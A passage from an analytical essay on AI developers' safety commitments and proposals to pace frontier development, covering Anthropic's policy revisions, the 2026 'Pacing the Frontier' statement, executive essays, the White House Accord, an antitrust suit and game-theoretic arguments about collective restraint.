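Later versions also allowed for careless rivals. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 version that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

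A clause like this makes sense for one company, because withholding a dangerous capability protects few people if anyone can already get it from a competitor. But when several companies adopt such clauses, the least careful developer can weaken everyone's safeguards.

#### The Opus 4 dispute

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 started a narrower argument. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before it had a model at the third, ASL-3. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but had not defined ASL-4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* treats this as a retreat from the promise. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it had called the protections "precautionary and provisional" and hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed them.

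#### The end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's main argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

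An Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the employee also conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

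Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. The employee is right that the text allowed the change. But the impression mattered more than the text for slowing a race, because a rival will hold back only if it believes that others will too, and it has little reason to believe that of a company that can rewrite its promise whenever competition gets harder. Anthropic published three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

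Anthropic was more restrained in the nine months after it dropped the pause commitment than in the two and a half years before. It began using Mythos Preview internally on the day it dropped the commitment. But six weeks later it announced that it was holding the model back from the public, and in November it disclosed a delay to pretraining, although the commitment no longer required either step.

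OpenAI, by contrast, slowed work on Astra in August, as its preparedness framework required. A written promise can therefore affect development, at least when it names a specific danger and the company's own tests show that a model may pose it.

### The return of restraint in 2026

By mid-2026 the companies were asking for a way to slow down together. In June, Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown or temporary pause (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm as Claude Team Warns Risks Could Spiral*). On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, 267 anonymous. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

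The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a stop or a pause. So the people building the models asked for less than the 2023 signatories had, even though they now considered the danger much closer.

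The statement did not commit any company to anything. Its signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI reported the same day that AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. OpenAI was therefore calling for a slowdown while relying heavily on AI to work faster.

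#### Amodei's essays

Amodei's first essay followed that month. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
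3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping its promises but doesn't slow it down. The second step would matter more if companies reached it, because a lab that agreed to slow down could then see whether its rivals had too. Amodei hoped that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research.

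In the November sequel, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Three cover risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit how fast AI advances, one by restricting the use of AI to build its successors and the other by directly controlling the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has taken a voluntary first step by waiting 14 days before using a new model in capability research. This is the only one of its new commitments that directly limits how it uses its models to make better ones.

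#### OpenAI's limit without a number

OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

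They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a better model has a lower score. A company can calculate it for an unreleased model, so a limit could apply to training as well as sales. But perplexity mainly measures what a model learns in pretraining, and recent gains have come increasingly from later stages, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

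Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two executives didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Landymore (2026) responds sarcastically to Altman's worries about the speed of AI in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*: "If only there was someone who could do something ..." That is a little unfair, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training twice, although the statement itself added no new delay.

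#### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

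The accord sets no limit on the speed of development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump backed the rapid construction of data centres the same day, which would, if anything, speed up AI development. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

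Informal norms of restraint have produced some deadlines. In December, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could later help enforce a speed limit if the companies or the government agreed on one.

#### The antitrust suit

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote to the labs, asking them to agree on a joint framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown").

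Competition law generally lets a company choose to sell less, but competitors who agree to do so together risk breaking it. This discourages companies from holding back releases jointly, which is more effective than doing so alone. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for "AI & Antitrust" in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

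Even if the subscribers lose, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep any talk of pacing vague. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything themselves.

### What lasted

The leading American developers now routinely release their most dangerous models in stages, publish results from safety tests, and check models for dangerous abilities before release. All three practices date from the early years, and some of this has become law. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic no longer follows the norm of staying behind the frontier, which was the only one of these early norms about who leads the race.

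| Norm | Position in late 2026 | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Used for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra | Delays the public, usually by no more than the nearest rival's lag |
| Published test results | Routine for major models | Small; the results show rivals what is possible but also make hidden leads less likely |
| Checks before release | Routine, and partly required by law | Delays releases by weeks; delays research only if the checks come before internal use |
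| Staying behind the frontier | Abandoned by Anthropic | Delays the public by weeks, or research by more if it also applies to training |

The surviving practices do little to hinder a company that wants to lead the market. A lab can test a model thoroughly, publish the results, give partners early access and still lead the market a month later. It can also use the extra weeks to fix faults that would have annoyed customers. Staying behind competitors, however, means giving up the lead every time, and that sacrifice grows as the lead becomes more valuable.

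Pre-release checks would affect the pace of AI progress most if companies ran them earlier. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and its new 14-day wait are small steps in that direction. If outside evaluators had to approve every model before a company could use it for research, these checks would limit how fast AI advances.

### Whether one company's restraint can spread

Carlsmith describes two ways a single developer can hold back. A leader can "burn" its lead by spending the time on safety without falling behind, but this gains little time when American companies are only weeks apart. It can also drop out of the race, which leaves the other developers to continue without it. Carlsmith therefore thinks much depends on collective restraint, and is more hopeful about national regulation than about agreements between countries.

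Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. Carlsmith disagrees, and gives an example with two countries. If one rushes and builds superintelligence first, it faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction but otherwise shapes the future. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent. If both go slowly, the chance might be 10 percent.

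Suppose a country values the future it would shape at 1 and extinction at 0. Rushing against a slow rival is worth 0.5. Going slowly together is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared future, so it is better than rushing if the shared future is worth more than about 0.56. But if the rival rushes, the country should rush too, since letting the rival win is worth less than 0.4. Above the 0.56 threshold, both countries rushing and both going slowly are therefore stable outcomes, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

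In such a game, public promises can help even when nobody enforces them, because they change what others expect. Withdrawing a promise does harm for the same reason. By arguing in February that others wouldn't pause, Anthropic may have made them slightly less likely to do so. But Carlsmith adds that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless.

#### Leading by example

Amodei's answer to the weakness of individual restraint is the "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors copy it. In hiring, for example, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Amodei thinks the approach works best for the company in the lead, but accepts that being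 ahead also speeds up the field.

This is a large change from the idea that Anthropic should stay slightly behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an essay that doesn't claim to be balanced, goes further, arguing that starting a "safety-first" company that competed on capabilities sped up AI so much that nothing Anthropic did later could make up for it.

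The evidence supports Amodei on safety practices, since safety frameworks spread through the industry and into law, but it doesn't show that one company's example can slow the field. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training over concerns about their own models and security, and no company is known to have slowed down because a rival did. The claim that Anthropic's founding did irreparable harm also goes beyond the evidence, since launching one product a few months earlier seems to have little effect.

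#### Stopping alone

Some critics want Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do, an idea they call SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly isn't enough. Even if Anthropic needed six more generations of Claude to reach a point of no return, and nothing else advanced during the waits, the 14-day rule would delay it by only 84 days. Häggström believes anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

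In Gan's racing model, a lab that nearly stops on its own delays AI by only about two months, but achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction possible under a common rule. Stopping alone is therefore easier to defend as a way to reduce risk than as a way to slow AI. It could slow AI more if the shock persuaded governments to restrain the remaining companies, which is presumably why supporters put "awareness" in the name.

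#### China

In Washington, the main objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't do the same. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to Chinese companies, whose open-weight models are catching up. Amodei shares some of this concern, and considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would instead seek agreements with China while keeping restrictions on chip exports, and points to a new hotline between the American and Chinese governments for reporting AI incidents.

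The objection is strong against an indefinite American pause. It is weaker against a short one, because slower American progress would probably slow Chinese developers too. It hardly applies to holding back a release, because the American company can keep training in the meantime, though it may lose some customers to Chinese companies.
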